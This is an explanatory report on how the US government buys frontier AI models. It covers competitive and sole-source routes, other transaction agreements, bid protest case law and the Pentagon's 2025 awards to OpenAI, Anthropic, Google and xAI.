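# Sole-source and competitive government buying of frontier AI

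## What does the government buy when it buys frontier AI, and what counts as competition?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a handful of companies make them. Since 2025 the US government has signed agreements to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for military and civilian work. US law generally requires agencies to let every responsible company bid for federal business, but it allows several other ways to buy. An agency can sometimes negotiate with just one company. It can also order from a catalogue with prices the government has already agreed with the sellers, or sign a special kind of agreement to which most procurement rules do not apply.

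Public records often make it hard to tell how open a purchase was. On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since that September) announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The notice, in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), doesn't mention competition, although many other entries on the same list give the number of offers. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, lists the agreement as "Competed" but the number of bidders as "Not Applicable". A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) split another $600 million evenly among Anthropic, Google and xAI, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

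Four rivals received military awards of the same size, which suggests that the military did not pick a favourite, but equal awards could result from either an open contest or four private negotiations. A contract can also be classed as competitive when only one company makes an offer. On the day of the OpenAI announcement, the Navy reported a contract of up to $467 million for aircraft testing support as competitively procured, with one offer received.

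### What the agency gets

An agency that buys frontier AI usually pays for access to a model rather than taking possession of it. The model runs on computers operated by the vendor or a cloud company, and government staff or software send it requests and get answers back. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reports that most of the contracts and agreements the auditors examined in depth were for services. Officials who ran some of the more sophisticated systems told the auditors that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms.

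Under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, OpenAI gives agencies free licences that normally cost $15 per user per month but still charges them for usage, at a 50% discount, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). When it launched its government business in 2025, OpenAI also offered hands-on support, advance notice of coming products and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security.

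Developers also update their models continually, so a contract that names a model may cover a rather different system a year after signing, and a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. GSA officials who run USAi, a platform through which agencies can use several companies' chat models, told GAO that they run the leading models through the same tests over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify prices that are often much higher.

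An agency may also buy a model through another company. In November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir, which builds data systems for governments, and Amazon Web Services to bring its Claude models into secure government environments, R&D World reported. Palantir is the integrator, meaning it builds Anthropic's models into the system the government uses, and Amazon supplies the cloud. In such a case the agency can contract with the integrator alone. The integrator then partly decides which model the agency gets, and the companies competing for the contract are integrators.

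### Why this is hard to buy

Only a small part of the AI industry works at the frontier, and an agency cannot easily turn to universities instead. Industry produced nearly 90% of the AI models that Stanford researchers classed as notable in 2024, up from 60% the year before. Procurement law works best when many firms could plausibly do the job. If only four could, an open competition may draw the same bidders as a private invitation to those four.

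The lead also changes hands, sometimes within months. A senior GSA official compared the present market to the search engines of the early 2000s and told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, which lost out to Google. But leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a contract under the standard rules can take two years to award. The Stanford researchers estimate that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would grow nearly thirtyfold in two years. Computing power is only a loose proxy for what a model can do, but a specification written at the start of a two-year procurement would probably describe an obsolete product by the end.

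Frontier AI is also general-purpose, so the government can buy it without first deciding what to use it for. A buyer normally starts from a requirement, such as a number of trucks with a given capacity, and later judges the supplier against it. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement covers "warfighting and enterprise domains", and a company spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*) that the applications were "yet to be determined – but could include all of our services". That may be a sensible way to explore a new technology, but it leaves little to hold a vendor to. The government has had this trouble with much narrower AI. The Pentagon first funded Maven, a program that analyses imagery to find potential targets, without well-defined requirements, and officials found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables.

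Finally, the vendor keeps some control after delivery. Unlike the maker of an army truck, a company that hosts a model, updates it and trains it to decline certain requests has a continuing say in how the military uses it, and it can write limits into its terms. An OpenAI official told reporters in June 2025 that every use under the Pentagon agreement had to comply with the company's policies, which barred using its services to develop or use weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Whether a vendor should have that power over a military customer is a separate dispute, but the terms of use are part of what the government buys.

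### The terms

Full and open competition, in which every responsible company may submit an offer, is the legal default. The Air Force's purchase of new avionics for its T-6A aircraft, which drew 12 offers and went to one company, Borsight, looks like a typical case. In a sole-source award, an agency negotiates a contract with one chosen company without inviting others to bid. The Navy awarded Georgia Tech's research arm a $14 million sole-source contract for work on quantum sensing and electromagnetic warfare, citing a legal exception for industrial mobilization and research capability. In a multiple award, several companies win places under the same solicitation. The Army, for example, chose five construction firms from 12 bids, and they now compete for each order under a $25 million contract.

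The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal contracts and sets standard clauses and procedures. The Department of Homeland Security followed it when it bought a fixed-price licence for facial-matching software for use at airports and elsewhere. According to Government Executive's *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (2026), the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the FAR in April 2025 to remove whatever statute does not require, most agencies have since worked from interim text, and the first formal proposals came in June 2026. A 2026 reference to "the FAR" can therefore mean the old text or the interim one.

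An other transaction (OT) agreement is a binding agreement, authorized by special statutes, to which most of the FAR does not apply. OpenAI's Pentagon award is a prototype OT, an agreement to build and try out a new capability. Officials start from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper" and write the terms they think the project needs. OTs are meant to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work because of its accounting rules, delays or claims on intellectual property. Pentagon spending commitments through OT agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024.

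A bid protest is a company's formal legal challenge to how an agency made an award or, under the definition on GAO's *Bid Protests* page, to the terms on which the agency invited offers. A company that lost the T-6A competition could have filed one with GAO arguing, for example, that the Air Force had misapplied its own criteria.

Reading headlines about these agreements requires distinguishing the ceiling, which is the most the government may pay, from the obligation, which is the money it has committed. OpenAI's agreement had a ceiling of $200 million and an obligation of $1,999,998 on the day of the award, about 1% of the ceiling. A low initial obligation is not suspicious in itself. Borsight's contract had a ceiling of $2.18 billion and an initial obligation of under $9 million. But the HigherGov copy of the OpenAI record, last modified in March 2026, still shows about $2.0 million obligated.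 By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and the recorded value had risen by one dollar.

### Competition, number of suppliers and rulebook

People who argue about "sole-source" AI deals often confuse three questions: whether companies competed for the award, how many suppliers the government ended up with, and which rules govern the deal. The answers vary independently. The awards below are all from the Pentagon's list for 16 June 2025.

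| Award | Did companies compete? | Suppliers | Rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borsight, T-6A avionics | Yes, 12 offers | One | FAR |
| American Electronic Warfare Associates, aircraft testing support | Yes, one offer | One | FAR |
| Five construction firms, Army | Yes, 12 bids, and again for each order | Five | FAR |
| Georgia Tech, quantum sensing | No | One | FAR |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, ship wireless networks | No, follow-on to a prototype OT | One | FAR |
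| OpenAI, frontier AI prototype | "Competed" in the record that HigherGov copies, with no number of bidders | One, then three rivals under separate agreements | OT |

As the table shows, an agreement outside the FAR can still involve competition. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires officials to use competitive procedures for prototypes "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves them a good deal of discretion. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon may award the larger production deal without a new competition if it used competitive procedures to choose the prototype's participants. A prototype can also lead to a sole-source contract under the FAR. The Navy used an exception for work that follows an OT prototype to award Booz Allen a contract worth up to $96 million, which it labelled sole-source. Readers need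 to look at both the prototype and the later contract to judge how much competition there was.

The inference also fails in the other direction. For purchases under the FAR, the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* counts GSA's procedures for its Multiple Award Schedule, the main government catalogue, as competitive. An agency that follows them has legally used full and open competition, even if it considers only companies already in the catalogue. GSA now sells ChatGPT to agencies this way. The same text lets an agency skip open competition when only one responsible source can meet its needs, and for the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard it extends that exception to cases where "only a limited number" can. This could matter a lot for frontier AI, because the Pentagon could in principle invite three or four companies, sign with all of them, and still be using the exception to competition.

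The number of suppliers matters separately because it is closest to what people usually want from competition. Four companies with agreements can put pressure on one another's prices and terms, however they got those agreements. But they do so only if the Pentagon moves work between them, and the number of awards doesn't show whether it does.

### How much anyone knows about which route works

In its April 2026 review, the most systematic look at federal AI buying so far, GAO concluded that it is too soon to tell which approaches will best meet agencies' needs under different circumstances. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at the Pentagon and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. It analysed the 44 contracts and agreements behind them and interviewed the officials responsible.

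The auditors chose the 13 cases for variety in technology, contract type and effect on citizens, and say the sample cannot be generalised. The review can therefore show that a problem occurs, but not how often, or whether it is more common under one route than another. It was not designed to compare the routes. The evidence on frontier AI is also limited, because only four of the 13 systems use generative AI. The others do things like spot seizures in patients or assess storm damage from the air. The 44 contracts and agreements date from September 2018 to February 2025, before the Pentagon's frontier agreements and before GSA's deals with the same companies, which the auditors examined "to a lesser extent".

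According to the review, better evidence has been slow to arrive partly because none of the four agencies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses because it did not improve enough on existing methods to justify the cost. The department documented no lessons, even though it had other suicide-prevention AI. All four agencies accepted the recommendation to start collecting such lessons.

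### What the route could affect

The route the government chooses for buying frontier AI affects, among other things, price and safety testing. Safety testing means checks by the vendor, the government or a third party on whether a system works and is safe for its intended use. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet, so testing depends largely on what the particular contract or agreement requires.

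The routes seem most likely to differ in transparency, meaning how much Congress, competitors and the public can find out about a deal. GAO has found that OT agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than FAR contracts.

Lock-in occurs when changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays with a worse or more expensive one. A company can win a contract in fair competition and still become very hard to replace. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but the Pentagon and other agencies that used Claude got six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). The deadline was political, so it is weak evidence of the real cost of switching.

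## How does each buying route work?

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 makes full and open competition the default and lists the exceptions. The Trump administration can rewrite the FAR, but only Congress can change the act. The FAR overhaul therefore changes much of the procedure but leaves the duty to compete and the list of exceptions in place.

For AI, the overhaul will probably matter most by changing where an agency looks first. According to GAO's April 2026 review, the FAR Council's new text generally requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when they can, and in some circumstances to use GSA's catalogue and other government-wide contracts. Because companies already sell chat and coding models to the public, an agency that wants one will often order from a catalogue instead of running its own competition.

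### Full and open competition

The agency works out what it needs, researches the market and advertises the opportunity on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. It then issues a solicitation, which sets out the work, the terms and the factors officials will use to judge offers. Officials score the offers against those factors, sometimes negotiate with the stronger bidders, and choose a winner.

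Officials must also choose a type of contract. A fixed price works when they can define the requirement well enough to settle a fair price at the start. If they can't, they may agree to reimburse the company's costs, within limits. Frontier AI fits neither type neatly, because the price per user or per request is usually known but the amount and kind of use are not.

Much of the delay comes before the award. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that getting a contract approved can take up to a year, on top of the required market research. But the FAR provides streamlined procedures for commercial products, so buying an existing model should take less time than commissioning a new one.

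A bidder that thinks the agency broke the rules can complain to the agency itself, to GAO, or to the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract and money claims against the government. It can challenge almost any step, including an unclear solicitation or a misapplied scoring factor. GAO must decide within 100 days and can only recommend a remedy, while the court can issue orders.

### Sole-source awards

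The act gives seven grounds for skipping full and open competition. An agency can do so when only one responsible source can meet the need, when the need is unusually urgent, or when it must maintain a supplier or research capability. The Navy used the last of these grounds for its Georgia Tech award. The other four cover international agreements, awards that another statute authorises, national security, and a finding by the head of the agency that the public interest requires an exception.

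For most of these grounds, the contracting officer must write a justification that names the ground, explains why the chosen company is the right one and describes the search for alternatives. Poor planning does not count as a reason to skip competition. The justification for a larger contract needs approval from a more senior official. The agency must remove trade secrets and other protected material, then publish the justification within 14 days of the award, or 30 days in urgent cases.

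Officials would struggle to argue that only one company can supply a frontier model when several sell similar ones. They could make a stronger case by defining the need narrowly, for example by requiring a model that already runs on a particular classified network. Only one company might meet that requirement, and only because the government had earlier helped it onto the network.

Judges review these justifications. In August 2025 the Court of Federal Claims rejected the Internal Revenue Service's reasons for a sole-source "bridge" contract, which temporarily covers a gap. The agency had relied on a Trump executive order, and the law firm Pillsbury summarized the ruling as meaning that executive orders don't override the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

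### Orders from a catalogue

An agency ordering from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule describes what it wants, asks some of the listed companies for quotes and places an order with one of them. It generally doesn't have to advertise to companies that aren't listed. For repeat purchases, it can set up a blanket purchase agreement, which fixes terms and prices for future orders without committing the agency to buy anything.

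Agencies also sign their own contracts that leave the quantity and timing of orders open. Contracting officers must favor awarding these to several companies where practicable, and those companies then compete for each order, as the Army's five construction firms do.

An agency that buys through an existing contract saves time but largely accepts the terms already in place. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) who wanted AI to help communities plan for disasters told GAO that a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines. They used an existing contract instead, which limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

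Companies in the catalogue can protest over an order. Law360's *GAO Rejects Protest Over DHS Geospatial Services Award* describes a company's failed complaint that a Secret Service solicitation was unclear about what "quoter" meant. Under most other multiple-award contracts, the law bars protests over orders below a set value and lets only GAO hear those above it, so the Court of Federal Claims often cannot hear them. Pillsbury reported that in September 2025 the court found it had no jurisdiction over United Aero Group's objection after the State Department gave helicopter maintenance to another company under an existing order. A company that misses the original competition may have no way to challenge work that the agency adds later.

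### Commercial solutions openings

A commercial solutions opening is a way of choosing companies, not a type of contract. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, set up to bring in commercial technology, published an early one in June 2016 and kept it open for five years. The record in GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) shows how it worked. The opening itself contained no specific request. Officials later posted short "areas of interest", each describing a problem, and companies replied with briefs explaining their solutions.

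Officials judged each brief against the problem on relevance, technical merit, viability and uniqueness, but did not compare the briefs with one another. Companies with promising briefs then gave presentations, and the unit invited the best to submit full proposals and negotiate.

This suits a buyer that has a problem but no specification, which is roughly the Pentagon's position with frontier AI. It also makes unfairness harder to prove, because a losing company has no ranking to dispute. An opening can lead to an OT agreement or, under a separate statute, to an ordinary contract, and the company's right to protest depends on which one is used.

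### Prototype OTs

Since 2022, the main statute for Pentagon prototypes has defined them to include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A chatbot that millions of people already use can therefore count as a prototype if the military is trying it out for something new.

At least one of four conditions must hold:

- a "nontraditional" defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
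- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A "nontraditional" contractor is any company that has not, in the past year, performed Pentagon work subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Size doesn't matter, so some of the world's most valuable technology companies can qualify. A traditional contractor can also meet the condition by giving a nontraditional one a significant role.

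The approval required depends on the expected cost, including all options. Up to $100 million, the statute requires no special approval. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting activity (the office that does the buying) must find in writing that one of the four conditions holds and that the OT is essential to the prototype's success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive must find the OT essential to critical national security objectives, and the defense committees in Congress must get 30 days' notice. The thresholds apply to each agreement separately, so four agreements with $200 million ceilings, like the frontier AI awards of 2025, would each fall in the middle band even though they could total $800 million.

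Few procurement clauses apply automatically, so the parties negotiate almost all the terms. The procurement ethics rules do apply, and agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records for up to three years after the final payment. A company is exempt from this requirement if it signed no other agreement with a government audit clause in the previous year, and the head of the contracting activity can waive it after notifying Congress.

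The Pentagon must use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable" when it awards prototype agreements. If an official decides that competition is impracticable, the Pentagon can still sign an agreement with one company. But it then can't use the shortcut to production, which is open only to companies chosen competitively.

Recent defense authorization acts have mostly made the route easier to use. The act passed in December 2024 moved approval in the middle band down from the senior procurement executive to the head of the contracting activity, and approval above $500 million down from an under secretary of defense. The act passed a year later corrected only the spelling of "Under Secretary" in this section of the law, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. As of early November 2026, Congress had not finished the next act. In Federal News Network's *The terms that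 govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026), Jim Carroll of the Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, said work on it would begin "almost immediately".

### From prototype to production

The Pentagon can make a follow-on production award without a new competition only if it chose the prototype's participants competitively and they completed the prototype. If it expects the award to cost more than $100 million, a senior acquisition official must find in writing that the legal conditions are met and that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives. The official notifies the defense committees at the time, not 30 days ahead. The four conditions on who may take part in a prototype don't apply again.

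The best-known dispute over this step began after an incident damaged computer servers in 2017. US Transportation Command, which moves military people and equipment, then wanted to shift its software to the cloud. The Defense Innovation Unit posted an area of interest that combined the command's needs with those of two other military offices. It received 21 briefs, picked five companies to present, heard from four, and invited two of those to submit proposals. In May 2017 the Army signed a six-month, $2.4 million prototype agreement with one of the two, REAN Cloud. A later change added work and raised the total to $9.0 million.

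In February 2018 the Army gave REAN a production agreement with a ceiling of $950 million, more than 100 times the value of the enlarged prototype. Transportation Command had estimated its own cost at about $117 million, but other parts of the Pentagon could also place orders. The public notice listed the value as $950,000. Oracle, which had not submitted a brief, protested on 20 February. Within two days senior Pentagon officials paused new orders, and by March they had directed the Army to cut the ceiling to $65 million.

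GAO sustained Oracle's protest on 31 May, 100 days after Oracle filed it. GAO does not usually hear protests over OTs, because they are not procurement contracts, but it will decide whether an agency had the authority to use one. The Army argued that Oracle had no standing because it had never taken part. GAO disagreed, because the advertised project differed materially from the one the Army bought. For example, the notice called for mapping and data analysis tools that Transportation Command did not want, and it did not mention that a production award would follow.

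Oracle also argued that REAN's work was an ordinary commercial service and therefore not a prototype. GAO rejected this because no other part of the Pentagon seemed to have used a similar automated process. This reasoning helps the Pentagon buy frontier AI as a prototype, and Congress later wrote much the same idea into the statute.

The Army lost for two other reasons. First, the law then allowed a production award without competition only if the prototype agreement provided for one, and REAN's did not. The Army pointed to a phrase about "possible follow-on production" in the original opening, but GAO held that a public announcement is not an agreement. Second, REAN hadn't finished the prototype. The Army had added the job of moving whole computing enclaves, and that work was still under way when the Army signed the production deal. GAO recommended that the Army end the production deal,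 pay Oracle's protest costs and, if it still needed the service, either hold a competition, write a sole-source justification or see whether it could lawfully use an OT.

Congress has since weakened one of these objections. In 2022 it allowed follow-on awards even when the request for proposals did not mention them, and in 2024 it allowed the Pentagon to make them as separate awards connected to the prototype. A missing production clause would probably not block an award today. The Pentagon must still show that the company completed the prototype, although Congress also lets it move one finished prototype from a consortium into production before the others are done.

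The 2022 change may matter most to companies that never bid. A large firm might reasonably ignore a $2 million prototype and only later learn that it led to a contract worth hundreds of millions. Oracle could complain partly because nobody had told it that a much larger contract could follow, but a company in that position now has a weaker case.

### Where a company can challenge an OT

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews only whether the agency had the authority to use an other transaction (OT). A company that thinks officials scored its prototype proposal unfairly has to file elsewhere, usually at the Court of Federal Claims. *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement* (McCarty, 2026) reports that challenges are increasing and also covers a third venue, the federal district courts.

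The Court of Federal Claims hears protests made "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement". Its judges disagree about whether that covers agreements that Congress exempted from procurement law. In a case Hydraulics International brought over upgrades to helicopter ground power units, a judge found a sufficient connection because the prototype helped the Army decide what to buy later, the legal publisher PubK reported. In another Army case, about a follow-on production award, the test was whether the government was acquiring products or services, whatever authority it used, according to PubK's summary.

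In February 2025 a U.S. Court of Federal Claims judge went further, calling the court "the de facto forum" for protests over Pentagon OTs, with perhaps a few exceptions. Raytheon had brought the case after the Missile Defense Agency dropped it from a prototype project for a missile interceptor. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that the judge emphasized the direct benefit the government would receive in products or services.

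Four months later another judge was more cautious. When Telesto Group challenged the Army's choice of companies to prototype new business software, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2025) called its jurisdiction over OTs "uncertain" and observed that the Federal Circuit, which hears its appeals, had not squarely settled the question. Telesto would have lost regardless of jurisdiction, because the judge found no prejudicial errors in the Army's evaluation. The judge also applied the usual rule that a company must object to flaws in a solicitation before the deadline for offers or lose the right to do so. Arnold & Porter's *Court of Federal Claims Specifies “Jurisdictional Blackout” During OT Prototype Phase* (2025) described a gap in the middle of the process during which the court could not review the agency's decisions.

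By November 2026 another judge had found that the court can hear some OT protests. Morrison Foerster's *Blue Water, Murky Seas* (2026) called the ruling the court's "Broadest Claim Yet" to this jurisdiction. The trend favours companies that want to sue, but until the Federal Circuit rules, whether the court hears a losing prototype bidder's protest may depend on which judge is assigned the case.

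### Buying through an integrator

When an agency buys a model through an integrator, the competition rules apply only to the integrator's contract, so an AI software company has little recourse if the integrator leaves it out. Percipient.ai tried to challenge this kind of exclusion in 2023. It argued that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose contractor CACI was running a project called SAFFIRE, had ignored a law that tells defense agencies to prefer commercial products. In *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. US* (2025), the Federal Circuit held, by seven votes to four, that only actual or prospective bidders for the government's contract may protest. The Supreme Court left the decision in place in January 2026 (Bleicher, *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai*, 2026). An AI developer that would sell only to the integrator therefore generally cannot protest, even if the agency broke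 the law on commercial products.

Subcontractors also struggle to collect from the government. The Federal Circuit ruled that the Air Force did not owe a subcontractor more than $8 million in expenses that it blamed on the main contractor's bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Fed. Circ. Says Air Force Needn't Cover Co.'s Unpaid Costs*. Law360's *Justices Won't Review DOD, Subcontractor Software Feud* describes a similar defeat for a subcontractor that claimed rights to software in an Army veterinary records system. An AI company working as a subcontractor depends on its contract with the integrator.

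### The routes side by side

| Route | Who may compete | What the agency must publish | Who may protest, and where | Default clauses | How the parties settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and open competition | Every responsible company | Notice and solicitation | Actual or prospective bidders, at the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | FAR clauses, fewer for commercial products | Contracting officer decides; company may appeal to a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
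| Sole-source award | Only the chosen company | Written justification, and usually advance notice | Companies that could have competed, in the same places | FAR clauses | As above |
| GSA schedule order | Companies in the catalogue | Generally no advertisement outside the catalogue | Catalogue companies that could have won the order, at the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | Those in the GSA contract, plus any the order adds | As above |
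| Commercial solutions opening | Any company that answers the call | The opening and each area of interest | Depends on whether it leads to a contract or an OT | Depends on the same | Depends on the same |
| Prototype OT | Whomever the agency invites, competitively where practicable | The OT statute requires no public notice; Congress gets notice above $500 million | GAO only on whether the agency had authority; the Court of Federal Claims is divided | Very few; the parties negotiate the rest | As the agreement provides |
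| Follow-on production OT | Only the prototype's participants | The OT statute requires no public notice; Congress gets notice above $100 million | GAO on whether the agency met the legal conditions; the Court of Federal Claims has heard such cases | Very few | As the agreement provides |
| Subcontract through an integrator | Whomever the integrator considers | Only what the integrator's own contract requires | Bidders for the integrator's contract, not the model's maker | Those the integrator passes on | Between the two companies |

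### A worked example

Suppose an Army command wants an AI system that reads mechanics' notes and predicts which trucks will break down. The companies and figures are invented. On 1 March the command posts an area of interest and gives companies three weeks to reply. Twelve companies reply, but Cedar, a large AI company, doesn't because it decides a small maintenance project isn't worth its time.

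Before the deadline, Cedar could ask GAO to rule that the Army has no authority to use an OT for this work. It could also go to the Court of Federal Claims if it thinks the notice is unfair. If it waits past the deadline, it will probably lose the right to challenge the notice.

The command sees four demonstrations and asks two companies, Alder and Birch, for full proposals. On 1 June it signs a nine-month, $8 million prototype agreement with Alder. Alder has never done work under the full federal cost accounting standards, which satisfies the condition on who may take part. The agreement needs no special approval at this price, but it must normally give GAO access to Alder's records.

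Birch believes that officials misread its proposal. GAO will not examine the scoring. The Court of Federal Claims might examine it if the judge follows the Raytheon ruling, or might decide that it cannot intervene at this stage. A rival's position is weakest here, when officials choose the company that may later get the large award.

In October the Army pays Alder another $4 million to make the system work on a classified network. In March it certifies the prototype as complete and signs a five-year production agreement with Alder, capped at $300 million, without inviting other companies to compete. Because the Army expects to spend more than $100 million, a senior acquisition official makes the written findings and notifies Congress.

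Cedar can now protest to GAO or the court that the Army did not choose Alder competitively, or that Alder hasn't finished the prototype. If the classified version still doesn't work, Cedar has a strong case, because the October change made that version part of the prototype, just as the enclaves became part of REAN's. If it does work, Cedar will probably lose, even if the notice never mentioned production. The Army would then have lawfully used a competition for $8 million to enter an agreement worth up to $300 million.

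If the Army had signed with Alder without a competition, the prototype agreement might still have been legal. But the Army would then have had to hold a competition for production or justify a sole-source award.

### The case for and against OTs

Supporters of OTs argue that they are fast. The REAN prototype took 74 days from public notice to signed agreement, while Veterans Affairs leaders said some standard contracts took two years. This comparison overstates the advantage of OTs, because an agency can also buy existing commercial software quickly through a catalogue order or the FAR's streamlined procedures. The advantage is clearer when the government wants something that isn't on sale yet, such as a model adapted to classified work. Even then, a fast award can later be undone, as REAN's was.

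OTs may also attract newcomers, such as a startup that doesn't want to adopt federal cost accounting standards for one customer. But purchases of commercial products are already exempt from most of those rules, so this argument is also strongest for custom development. It is unclear whether the largest AI companies needed an OT to sell models they already offered to everyone.

Intellectual property is perhaps the best argument for using an OT. Under the standard rules, the government's rights in technology developed under a contract depend partly on who paid for the development. An AI company may fear losing control of a model worth billions of dollars, and an OT lets the two sides write terms that suit the deal. But the government has to know what to ask for, because an OT mostly lacks the standard clauses that give some protection to a buyer who doesn't think to ask. Officials at all five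 agencies in GAO's 2026 review reported trouble getting access to technical experts. FEMA staff could not share AI damage assessments with other federal and state agencies because they had not obtained the data rights at the start. The office that runs Maven held a two-day meeting on data rights, and its officials still wanted more training afterwards.

OTs risk weaker accountability, as GAO has warned, because fewer clauses apply automatically, the right to audit has exceptions, and rivals have fewer ways to challenge a decision. Under White House guidance on AI purchases, agencies may need more transparency when a system supports "high-impact" uses, such as decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

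The REAN case supports the warning, because the Pentagon paused and shrank a $950 million award only after a competitor protested. But one case isn't enough to tell how often OTs go wrong, and protests over ordinary contracts succeed too. Congress has so far given more weight to speed. In 2017 it told the Pentagon to prefer OTs in science, technology and prototyping programs where the secretary finds them appropriate.

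## Were the Pentagon's frontier AI agreements really competed?

The Pentagon made its 2025 frontier AI awards as prototype other transaction agreements (OTs), which have almost no publication requirements. The public evidence on how open the awards were is therefore limited to press releases, a commercial copy of the federal award database and some contract papers that journalists obtained by suing. Based on that evidence, the Pentagon probably met the legal standard for competition, but nothing public shows that any of the four winners had to beat a rival.

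### The four awards of 2025

OpenAI signed first, on 16 June 2025. A day later a CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the office would announce partnerships with other frontier AI companies "in the coming weeks", so it was evidently already planning several awards. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling.

OpenAI is easy to count twice because it appears in both announcements. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* listed it among the July winners and also mentioned a "similar contract" from June. The database has consecutive entries, one per company, so the ceilings total $800 million rather than $1 billion.

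The entries are nearly identical. Google's entry, HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, and Anthropic's, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, each show a two-year prototype OT with $1,999,998 obligated, the same amount the Pentagon had committed to OpenAI a month earlier. The fourth entry, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, has the same terms and start date but names AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco and never mentions xAI. Since xAI is the only company in CDAO's announcement without an entry, it very probably signed as AIQ Phase, and a search for "xAI" could easily miss the award.

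In September 2025 DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reported that no public contracting records for the four deals had appeared online. HigherGov's copies of the records have a last-modified date of 15 August, so the records existed in some form by then, and the government may have released them later.

The Pentagon announced a value of $200 million for each agreement, but the database entries give each a potential value of about $2 million, so HigherGov marks them all as fully funded. Together the four companies had just under $8 million in commitments. Only OpenAI's entry runs into 2026. The other three date from August 2025, so they don't show what the Pentagon committed afterwards.

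These sums may understate the Pentagon's spending on frontier models. CDAO's July announcement also described access through other channels, including an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage, and models inside existing platforms such as Maven. Agencies pay for that use under separate contracts, so the four prototype entries would not include it.

Some press accounts got the type of agreement wrong. Washington Technology's July article described the four companies as competing for task orders under a new Pentagon "vehicle", which would make the awards an ordinary multiple-award ordering contract. A month earlier, its article *OpenAI awarded $200M DOD prototype contract* had correctly described OpenAI's deal as an other transaction (OT) agreement. All four entries list separate prototype OTs, and none mentions task orders. Anthropic also describes its own award as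 a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement".

The mistake is understandable, because CDAO itself called the awards contracts, as did the Google executive who announced the company's award (Kelly, 2025). xAI also announced that agencies could buy its products through GSA's catalogue, which is an ordering system. The difference matters because under four separate OTs the Pentagon can give more work to one company without asking the others for an offer.

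### The solicitation

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the OpenAI entry, records that CDAO chose the company by "program solicitation", meaning a published call for proposals. The related opportunity field, where a reader might look for the call, is "None". The other three entries have the same values in both fields.

The call most likely to have led to the agreements is CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, which opened on 1 May 2025. It was part of the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a commercial solutions opening through which companies pitch AI and data products to the Pentagon. FedOps (2025), which reposts federal notices, lists the marketplace's number as W519-23-S-CTSM. No award entry cites that number, so the link is inferred from the office, the subject, the timing and CDAO's stated plan to make several awards from May onwards.

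CDAO defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments. It wanted four kinds of product:

- platforms that give staff general access to frontier models;
- applications for particular jobs, from logistics and command to financial management;
- supporting tools, such as benchmarks, guardrails and monitoring software;
- specialized computing hardware and infrastructure.

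Companies applied by submitting a five-minute video, but those that already had a suitable pitch in the marketplace did not need to apply again. CDAO said it might favour products that already ran on government networks, and that it might ask for more information or an unclassified demonstration.

This was an easy way to apply, open to a startup selling test software as well as a company with a leading model. But the call gave little idea of how much the agreements could be worth. CDAO expected to award about $50 million in fiscal year 2025, spread over several contracts in the four areas. The $8 million it committed to the four AI companies fits within that budget, but the $800 million in ceilings is sixteen times that budget. A company that decided in May 2025 that a share of $50 million wasn't worth applying for might have applied if it had known about the ceilings.

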